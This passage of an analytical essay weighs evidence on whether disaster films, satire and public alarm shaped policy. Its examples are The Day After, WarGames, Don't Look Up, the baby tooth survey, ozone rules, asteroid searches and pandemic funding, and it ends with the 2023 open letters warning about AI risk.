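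*The Day After* had little room to increase support for a nuclear freeze, which as many as eight in ten Americans already backed in polls by 1982. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, and viewers could be horrified by the film without learning anything about whether to trust the Soviets. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC and said that American policy had long rested on the view that nuclear war was unacceptable. The surveys may therefore reflect his reply as well as the film.

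Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about other things. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive one. Schofield and Pavelchak described these reactions as depressive.

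These results are compatible with the telephone surveys, because a person can think about nuclear war more often and still want the same policy. The rise in intentions is harder to interpret, because people who feel powerless often don't do what they say they will and, judging by the counts of calls and letters, few acted quickly.

Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the effect. Other news may have contributed too, and a before-and-after survey can't separate its effects from the film's. According to Powell, the astronomer Carl Sagan was running a media campaign in the same period to publicise the theory that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter". Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

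People also interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families who discussed it on a television news programme: the Bartons, who supported disarmament, and the Levys, who opposed it. Both families agreed that the film's message was hostile to nuclear deterrence. The Bartons welcomed it as a slap in the face to the complacent, while the Levys called it propaganda. Neither family could name a particular part of the film that supported or undermined their position.

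### Who chooses to watch

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, shows global warming setting off a sudden ice age. The researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after it opened and found that 83% of those who had seen it were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. But only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film, so even if it caused the whole difference, it would have raised the share of all adults who were worried by only about one percentage point.

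The film may not have caused the whole difference, because people choose which films to see. Suppose that 100 people worry about climate change and 100 don't, and that 40 of the worried people watch a film but only 10 of the others do. Even if the film changes nobody's mind, 80% of the viewers will be worried, compared with 40% of everyone else. Leiserowitz adjusted for people's politics, which removes only part of this problem, since two people who vote the same way can differ in how much they already care about the climate.

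Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed the same British cinemagoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, which avoids the problem that people who choose to see a climate film may already differ from those who don't. The viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would lead to extreme events. A spectacular disaster film may draw attention to a real danger while making it seem fictional.

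*Don't Look Up* (2021) is a comedy about two astronomers who discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, while the president, the television presenters and much of the public refuse to take the threat seriously. Its makers meant the comet to stand for climate change. Netflix viewers watched the film for a record 150 million hours in one week, equivalent to about 65 million complete viewings.

Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people in April and May 2022 for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film had stronger pro-environmental attitudes. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. In theory, it makes a story persuasive because people caught up in the plot have little attention left for arguing with the message. But the causation could also run the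 other way, since people who already worried about the climate had more reason to find the film absorbing.

Marshall and Lu used a national survey with more than 2,700 responses to estimate how watching the film *Don't Look Up* affected support for immediate government action. In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, a newsletter for the climate communication group Potential Energy, they reported changes of +1% among Democrats, +9% among independents and −15% among Republicans. If the three groups had watched in equal numbers, support would have fallen slightly on average.

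Self-selection can't easily explain the Republican result. A researcher writing for The Conversation expected the film to attract people who were already concerned about the climate and to put off those it mocked. If so, Republicans who watched it should have been more sympathetic than other Republicans, but they appeared to be less so. However, only a minority of those 2,700 people can have been Republicans who had seen the film, so the true figure could be far from 15%.

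The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Republicans who felt insulted by the film are unlikely to have been deeply engaged with it, so Merry and Payne's finding about engaged viewers probably doesn't apply to them. But film-makers can't choose to have only engaged viewers, so a campaign that used the film to win votes for a climate law would need to know its effect on everyone who saw it.

### When viewers treat it as just a joke

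Satire might persuade people who would reject the same point in an editorial, because working out a joke takes some attention and people enjoying themselves are less inclined to argue. But in experiments by Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007), people followed funny messages about social issues closely and without much criticism, then discounted them as jokes that had no bearing on their own opinions.

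A satirist who says the opposite of what he means can also be misunderstood. In 2009, Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed Americans a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who then played a pompous conservative presenter. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said.

A plainer joke seems to carry less of this risk. In 2014 John Oliver's comedy programme made fun of television debates that pit one climate scientist against one sceptic. He staged a debate in proportion to scientific opinion, with three sceptics facing 97 scientists. In an experiment by Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight, participants who were shown the segment were more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists did. The effect on their view of what scientists believe was stronger among people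 with little interest in science. Because the researchers decided who watched, the difference can't be explained by who chose to watch. But the experiment tested one short clip on a factual question, so it can't show whether anyone went on to support a carbon tax.

Oliver's joke was at the expense of television producers, while *Don't Look Up* makes fun of almost everyone. According to Little, in *The use of satire to communicate science in Don't Look Up*, the film's humour depends mostly on feeling superior to somebody. That divides people into those who laugh and those who are laughed at, which does no harm when the target is a politician the satirist doesn't hope to convert. But the film also mocks ordinary people. One astronomer's parents tell her they favour the jobs the comet will create, and a crowd wears red baseball caps with the film's title as a slogan. Some of the voters climate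 campaigners most need could recognise themselves in these characters.

Ridicule can sometimes change people's behaviour. Little cites the argument that people conform to avoid being laughed at, but adds that this depends on whether they respect the person laughing. Viewers may not respect rich and broadly liberal film stars. The film also never mentions climate change, so people who don't follow the subject can miss the point of many jokes.

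Viewers who already agree with the film may simply enjoy seeing fools exposed. They may assume that they would have looked up, and so see nothing to change in themselves. The Conversation's contributor thinks the film could have a more useful effect, because being in on the joke can give climate activists a sense of belonging, and belonging to a group is one of the better predictors of whether a person takes part in activism. Neither survey of the film's audience shows which effect was more common.

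The film shows viewers few ways to act. Mede (2022), in *Science communication in the face of skepticism, populism, and ignorance*, objects that it portrays the public as a passive mass and gives activists only a minor part, as odd outsiders. The scientists try everything and fail, which Mede concedes conveys urgency, but he thinks viewers may infer that nothing works against science denial. In Witte's model of fear appeals, people who reach that conclusion stop trying to reduce the danger. Leonardo DiCaprio, one of the stars, seems to have noticed this problem. He wrote on Twitter that people could still stop the climate crisis even if they couldn't stop the comet.

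### Three films that presidents watched

A film that leaves most of its audience unmoved could still affect policy if it influences a national leader. People often say this happened with three films, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The 1983 thriller *WarGames* is the best candidate for a work of fiction that changed policy. In it, a teenager with a home computer breaks into the network of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* dates Reagan's viewing to June 4, 1983, at Camp David. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a book extract published by Barnes & Noble. Reagan described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen.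 A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Officials then spent months on studies and working groups. On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of government computers.

The film's influence here is documented. It prompted the president to ask a particular question, and his officials' work on that question ended in a signed order. However, the account rests on one journalist, Fred Kaplan, who is the source for both The War Zone and Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare, Secrecy*.

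Vessey needed only a week to confirm the danger, so somebody in the government must already have understood it. The film led the president to ask about the danger, but it didn't determine the government's response. The directive gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, a leading part in protecting civilian as well as military computers. Members of Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 reversed that part of the policy by putting a civilian agency in charge of most unclassified government systems.

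The story about *The Day After* is better known, but the evidence for it is weaker. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) makes the claim in its title. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for October 10 says that he watched a tape of the film at Camp David that morning and that it "left me greatly depressed." But he took it as a reason to do everything possible to maintain a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

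On November 18, two days before the broadcast, Reagan (1983) called *The Day After* "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary. He planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue what his administration was doing. Shultz then did roughly that on ABC. On the day of the broadcast, Reagan (1983) wrote about Israeli air attacks and an old Robin Hood film he had watched that afternoon, but didn't mention *The Day After*.

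The entry for November 18 contains other reasons for a change of mind. Reagan called the briefing he had just received on the American plan for nuclear war "a most sobering experience." He had also come to think that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that the United States should tell them it did not intend to launch one. Earlier that month, according to Overpeck, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear strike.

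Reagan's distress at the film is documented, but the evidence that it changed his policy is anecdotal. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan continued to insist on placing new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), which argues that the film helped to shift American strategy, acknowledges that the deployment went ahead. In his memoirs, Reagan connected the film with his wish to speed up missile defence research, which Meyer is very unlikely to have intended. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, but by then four years had passed and the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

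Another such story concerns President Biden, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in the summer or autumn of 2023. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew at the start. On October 30 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Fortune (2023) turned this into a claim that the Entity had helped inspire the order.

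Reed's remark doesn't go that far, since it suggests that Biden was already worried. The Independent reports that Biden watched the film outside the official meetings. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the signing that his science advisers had concentrated on AI at two meetings and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more. A final session in the Oval Office, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70. The White House had also called in the heads of leading AI companies in May, two months before the film reached cinemas. No one has traced any part of the order to the film, so this example is also an anecdote.

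The movie connection was still useful to the order's opponents. American Family Association's *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023) quotes a critic who complained that leaders of all kinds get their idea of AI from science fiction. He conceded that killer robots "really could be a thing" but thought other dangers were more important. An official who admits to being alarmed by a thriller makes it easy for critics to dismiss the policy without discussing its contents.

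All three stories are also subject to selection bias. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and nobody writes articles about the ones that led to nothing. The *WarGames* case shows that a film can influence policy when it prompts a president to ask a question his staff can answer within a week, and the remedy places no noticeable burden on voters. Even this case doesn't make films a dependable way to reach officials.

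### Whom the joke is on when the subject is AI

In March 2023 the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked at a White House briefing about a warning that, because of AI, "literally everyone on Earth will die." People in the room laughed, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, remarked on his delivery. Shapira later put the exchange alongside clips from *Don't Look Up* and said he felt he was in the same position as the film's scientists.

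This laughter is weak evidence that nobody in power was listening, though people who fear AI often cite it as proof. Reporters may laugh at a startling sentence in a routine briefing whatever they think of the danger, and Biden signed his order seven months later. But the laughter was at the expense of the people giving the warning, and jokes with other targets point towards different policies.

| Target of the joke | Example | What the audience may conclude |
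|---|---|---|
| People who give the warning | The White House briefing | Nothing needs to be done |
| The technology | Jokes about chatbots' silly mistakes | Something this stupid can't be dangerous |
| People who ignore the warning | *Don't Look Up* | Governments should listen to the scientists |
| People who own the technology | *Mountainhead* | Governments should restrain the owners |

Soon after that briefing, the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote about the film in *Time*. He argued in the April 2023 essay that *Don't Look Up* described the response to advanced AI even better than the response to climate change. He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and compared this with a survey of AI researchers.

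The satire in *Don't Look Up* works because its scientists are 99.78% certain that the comet will hit, so doubting them is foolish. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen. A 10% chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of effort, but someone who questions that estimate isn't dismissing a near-certainty, as the film's president does. Viewers who accept the comparison between the comet and AI have taken a side in the researchers' disagreement before hearing any argument.

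David Sirota, who co-wrote *Don't Look Up*, applies the film differently. He told Shapira that he feels he is living in it when the Trump administration tries to deregulate AI and stop others from regulating it. He also said he isn't ultimately a "doomer". In the film, a technology billionaire who wants to mine the comet persuades the president to call off a mission to deflect it. Someone who identifies the danger with that billionaire will want limits on corporate power, and may have no opinion about superintelligence.

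In *Mountainhead*, a 2025 television film by Jesse Armstrong, four technology magnates spend a weekend at a mountain house and discuss which countries they might take over. Meanwhile, fake videos made with AI tools that one of them has just released set off violence around the world. The AI never escapes human control, and the harm comes from what its owners allow. The film therefore suits an argument for making companies liable for their products better than one for halting the development of more powerful systems.

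The same event can inspire jokes about different targets. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, a comedian could have mocked him for sounding like a prophet, the company for building something its own staff feared, or politicians for their indifference. Only jokes about the company or politicians would put any pressure on a government. No survey or experiment appears to have tested whether *Mountainhead*, or comedians' jokes about the warnings that September, changed anyone's opinion.

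*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in March 2026, is a documentary, but its makers want the mass audience that fiction usually gets. It includes interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other industry leaders. Tristan Harris, who appears in it, told Shapira that he hoped to reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas who find the subject too technical. He also appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that Shapira says reached 100 million people.

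An audience of that size would not guarantee an effect, as *The Day After* showed, and no one has published measurements of how *The AI Doc* affected its viewers' opinions. Ted Tremper, one of its producers, gave the example of his father, who leaned forward while watching, said "Wow" and understood. Shapira worried about what happens next, because he has met many people who hear the case, agree with it, call it food for thought and go back to what they were doing. The film's supporters send such people to a website where they can demand a say in decisions about AI.

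## Did lasting protection come from public alarm?

The strongest protection did not always follow the greatest public alarm. Governments have had decades to deal with fallout from nuclear tests, ozone depletion, asteroid impacts and pandemics, so it is possible to compare how alarmed the public was about each risk with what governments enacted and whether it lasted.

### Baby teeth and the 1963 test ban

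In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. Wind and rain spread the debris, including strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs as if it were calcium. The strontium fell on pastures, got into cows' milk and ended up in children's bones and teeth. In March 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September, and newspapers around the world covered the story. For most other people the danger was distant, because any cancers would appear years later and doctors wouldn't be able to tell which ones fallout had caused.

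The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, used baby teeth to measure children's exposure to strontium-90. It began asking families for teeth in December 1958 and collected about 300,000 over 12 years. The first published results, which WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey* dates to November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. That month, an estimated 50,000 American women marched against nuclear tests in a protest called Women Strike for Peace.

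In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis, presented the tooth results to the US Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

Some accounts give the survey more credit than the dates support. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests it probably contributed, along with grassroots activism, to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests in 1959, but the survey had published no results by then. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. Nobody could have known this when the Senate voted, because children born in 1963 had not yet lost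 any teeth. The figure announced in 1963 was a thirtyfold rise since 1951.

Public alarm probably did more to win Senate votes for the test ban treaty than to start the negotiations. President Kennedy was already seeking a ban, as PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* acknowledges, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, another reason to reach an agreement. But when Kennedy announced the deal, he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones". He would have had less reason to use that argument if parents had not been worried. He also needed two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

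According to PeaceVoice, the average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in four years. Researchers at Harvard are still studying how early exposures affected the donors' health. The three countries have kept to the ban on open-air tests, but they went on testing underground, which the treaty allowed. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986. The Vintage News (2022) notes that about 33 years passed before governments signed a ban on all nuclear tests, and that treaty has still not come into force.

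Alvarez and Mangano (2022) describe the tooth survey as research combined with a political movement to end the nuclear arms race. The movement won lasting protection from fallout but not from nuclear war, the larger danger. Parents had less reason to protest once the tests had moved underground.

### A boycott based on a calculation

The warning about the ozone layer began with less evidence than the warning about fallout, because nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. In June 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, they forecast that if production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would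 lose 5–7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30–50% by 2050.

The American press covered the warning intensively. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that Americans quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, even though an executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays, and American production of such sprays fell by nearly 95%.

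The aerosol ban cost little because people could switch to a pump or a roll-on deodorant. Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress dealt first with uses that already had substitutes and put off the rest. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze the remaining uses, industry blocked it. Concern faded, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known earlier what they knew by then.

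European governments did even less, relying mainly on voluntary codes. Sunstein attributes this partly to a relatively indifferent public and partly to companies such as Imperial Chemical Industries, which had great influence over the British government. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy likewise found that reactions were strongest in countries with interested media and vocal environmental movements. This comparison supports the view that public pressure matters, but it can't separate the effects of pressure and economic interests. Britain, for example, earned a good deal of foreign currency from CFC exports.

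### What the image of a hole did

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. People called the thinned area a hole, and it grew to the size of the United States. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production and use by 1998. They agreed to a complete ban in amendments in 1990 and 1992.

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why the public understood ozone depletion better than climate change. He assumed that most people know little science and need a familiar idea to make sense of a technical threat. According to Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse*, his answer was that journalists and scientists described the ozone layer as a shield, like the force fields around spaceships in science fiction, so anyone could see why a hole in it was bad. Ungar's *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*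 (2000) argues that climate change did not produce the same understanding and concern. The usual metaphor for it, a greenhouse, suggests a warm place where plants do well.

AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) recounts that a few outspoken scientists made the public fully aware of climate change during the hot American summer of 1988. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) argues that scientists' claims attracted little attention until that summer's drought, and that people became less receptive as concern about the drought faded. The ozone hole, by contrast, came back every southern spring, and satellites supplied new pictures of it.

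Ungar's explanation works better for the 1980s than for the 1970s. Americans gave up their spray cans about a decade before anyone knew of the ozone hole. They may have responded to the idea of a shield, or simply to the fear of skin cancer. The hole alone doesn't explain the treaty either, because governments signed it six months before scientists attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988. *The ozone story* credits the discovery of the hole and irrefutable evidence with ending the stalemate between scientists and industry, but governments reached their first agreement before that evidence was complete.

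Sunstein accepts that the vivid discovery helped transform the negotiations, but he thinks costs and benefits mattered more. The EPA and President Reagan's economic advisers both estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. The advisers found that preventing them would be worth far more than it cost, so the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. The same kind of calculation made the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, look like a bad deal for Americans. Some people also think Reagan overruled officials who opposed the ozone treaty partly because he had twice had skin cancer removed.

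### Were the substitutes already available?

Many people attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to industry already having replacements for CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that the treaty offered DuPont more profitable markets as its CFC business became less profitable, though they also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

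In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment to use them. Manufacturers had largely stopped this research around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new rules.

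Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. Dugoua compared the later figures with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, and estimated that the treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%. When she used a weighted mix of the other chemicals as the comparison, the estimates were 135% and 180%. The number of patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, rather than in the immediate burst that would be expected if companies had been hiding finished inventions until then.

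The treaty therefore seems to have brought many of the substitutes into use, rather than the other way round. Dugoua's yearly counts can't completely separate the treaty's effect from the effect of the 1988 finding about what caused the ozone hole, because the rise in patents became statistically clear only in 1989. But consumer pressure probably didn't cause the rise, since patents rose just as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered.

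Public alarm contributed mainly before the treaty, and did so indirectly. After the aerosol ban, American companies had less to lose from an international agreement and good reason to want their foreign competitors to face similar rules. The treaty then kept working without a boycott because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and because each round of cuts encouraged research that made the next round cheaper. CFC production fell by more than 80% within a decade.

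### Looking for asteroids without much outrage

Nobody marched or organised a boycott over asteroids, and there was no company to blame. Astronomers had long urged governments to look for those that might hit the Earth, and a NASA working group published a plan for a search in 1992. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some larger than the Earth. Nobody was in danger, but the pictures were spectacular, and members of Congress asked NASA for a search programme. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the nearby asteroids at least one kilometre across. Two popular films about impacts from space came out that year, but Congress had made its request four years earlier.

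NASA met the goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it did not provide enough money. By the deadline, astronomers had found well under half. The search budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, the year after an undetected asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) reports that scientists still want more telescopes for the search.

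Early detection matters because a small push can be enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes years in advance. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its path. Torbet (2026), in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid*, writes that even a relatively small intervention like this could deflect a very large asteroid, given enough time.

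On December 27, 2024, astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which was about 60 metres wide, and they later calculated that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. In January 2025, two days after the estimated probability of impact passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, using for the first time a procedure that had existed for more than a decade (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The network had to act at 1% whether or not anyone outside astronomy was paying attention.

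The estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked at about 3%, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, and fell to 0.001% in February 2025 as observers measured the orbit more accurately. A 4% chance of hitting the Moon remained until the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. ESA now expects it to miss the Moon by more than 20,000 km (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). Some news outlets were slower to stop presenting the asteroid as a danger. The headline of OKDIARIO's *La NASA, obligada a activar la defensa planetaria* said the asteroid had forced NASA to activate planetary defence, but the article itself reported no significant risk.

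The asteroid programme is good evidence that experts can win lasting protection without public anger. But it was cheap, required nobody to give anything up, and still fell far behind its second goal. More public pressure might have got the telescopes built sooner.

### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Pandemics have caused far more alarm than asteroids, but governments have repeatedly let their defences weaken after an outbreak. Public health specialists call this the cycle of panic and neglect. After someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, Congress increased the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies to about $940 million a year. By 2019 the grant had fallen to about $675 million, before accounting for inflation, although SARS, swine flu and Ebola had all made news since. When Ebola reached the United States in 2014, Congress approved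 $5.4 billion in emergency money. Much of that money went to the outbreak itself and could not replace steady funding.

COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost everyone's life. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over the following decade to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded most of it. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, when experts estimated that the world needed to spend about an extra $10 billion a year on preparedness. Donors pledged roughly $2 billion in total over the fund's first two years.

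Some of the public anger also worked against preparedness. People who had lost income or missed funerals often blamed the officials who imposed the restrictions. By late 2021, at least half of the US states had passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers.

The main international response is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. No country can ratify it yet because governments have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

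Richer and poorer countries disagree about how binding that exchange should be. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries could then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving vaccines. Negotiators also have to settle what contracts companies would sign and which laboratories would handle the samples.

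WHO member states missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) in May 2026. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged countries to work urgently because the next pandemic was "a matter of when, not if" (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). But delegates who met that September described a calm atmosphere, and some had agreed that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). By November, member states were aiming for May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 began to spread around the world (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

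Careful drafting may produce a better treaty, but the countries negotiating it face much less pressure than in 2020, when the disagreement over who gets vaccines was already obvious.

### Why a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

People may not keep paying for preparation even when it succeeds. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Programmers feared that this fault, known as Y2K, would disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing it, and the US government estimated that this work cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

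That outcome could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. To tell which, one has to look at computers that nobody repaired. In Sheffield, England, a hospital system that mishandled the new dates gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, so the fault could do harm. But Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States and also had few serious breakdowns. They relied less on computers and may have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed, but their experience still suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary.

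This ambiguity helps explain why voters give politicians so little credit for preparedness. It also makes past successes easy to misremember. People who no longer hear about the ozone layer may assume the danger was never serious, when governments removed most of its cause. The scare over 2024 YR4 was different, because that asteroid was always going to miss Earth. Astronomers needed the search programme to find this out, but there was no disaster for it to prevent in 2025.

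### What the four cases have in common

| Danger | Who warned | What made it news | Public reaction | What governments did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Scientists and residents | Sick fishermen, strontium-90 in baby teeth | Large protests | Banned open-air tests in 1963 | Yes, but the arms race continued |
| Ozone loss | Chemists | Skin cancer, later the "hole" | Boycott of sprays in the US, little in most of Europe | US aerosol ban in 1978, Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Yes, and the rules became stricter |
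| Asteroids | Astronomers | Comet impact on Jupiter | Curiosity, little anger | Search goals in 1998 and 2005 | Yes, but the second goal was missed |
| Pandemics | Epidemiologists | Outbreaks, then COVID-19 | Enormous, partly against restrictions | Emergency money, WHO agreement in 2025 | Funding fell after earlier outbreaks, agreement not in force |

The asteroid search shows that governments sometimes act without public outrage, and the response to COVID-19 shows that even extreme alarm may not produce lasting protection. But these cases can't show how much alarm usually helps. There are only a handful of them, and because they are all famous, they leave out the warnings that attracted no attention and led to nothing.

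Governments kept the protections that required little sacrifice, or less over time. They could still test bombs underground, and chemical companies could sell other products instead of CFCs. Pandemic preparedness needs new money every year, and the WHO agreement would require some countries to give up things they value. This explanation fits all four cases, but so do others. For example, only three governments had to agree on the test ban, and a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The astronomers did not have to defeat an industry that stood to lose money, so their success is weak evidence that chemists working quietly could have got CFCs banned.

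## What did warnings about AI achieve before the incidents of 2026?

In 2023 the people warning about AI were in much the same position as the chemists who warned about spray cans in 1974. They had an argument that worried other experts, but nobody had yet seen damage on the scale they feared. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces their argument in the British press back to 2007. When the astronomer Martin Rees and two others set up a Cambridge centre to study existential risks in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Far more people took notice after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

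### What the two letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on March 22, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. The signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

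By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 31,810, so about 87% of the total came in the first six weeks. Signing may have slowed partly because the request made less sense once companies had moved on to more powerful models, so the slowdown doesn't prove that people stopped caring. A new statement that the institute published in 2025 attracted more than 134,000 signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

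The second letter of 2023 was a single sentence of 22 words. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin reported that the statement proposed no measures because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

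*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement published the day the statement was released, described the organisers' hope of bringing the risk further into the "overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. The statement did well by that standard, since the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech less than four months later. The March letter failed at its main aim, because no leading company paused and no government forced one to.

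### What governments did, and when

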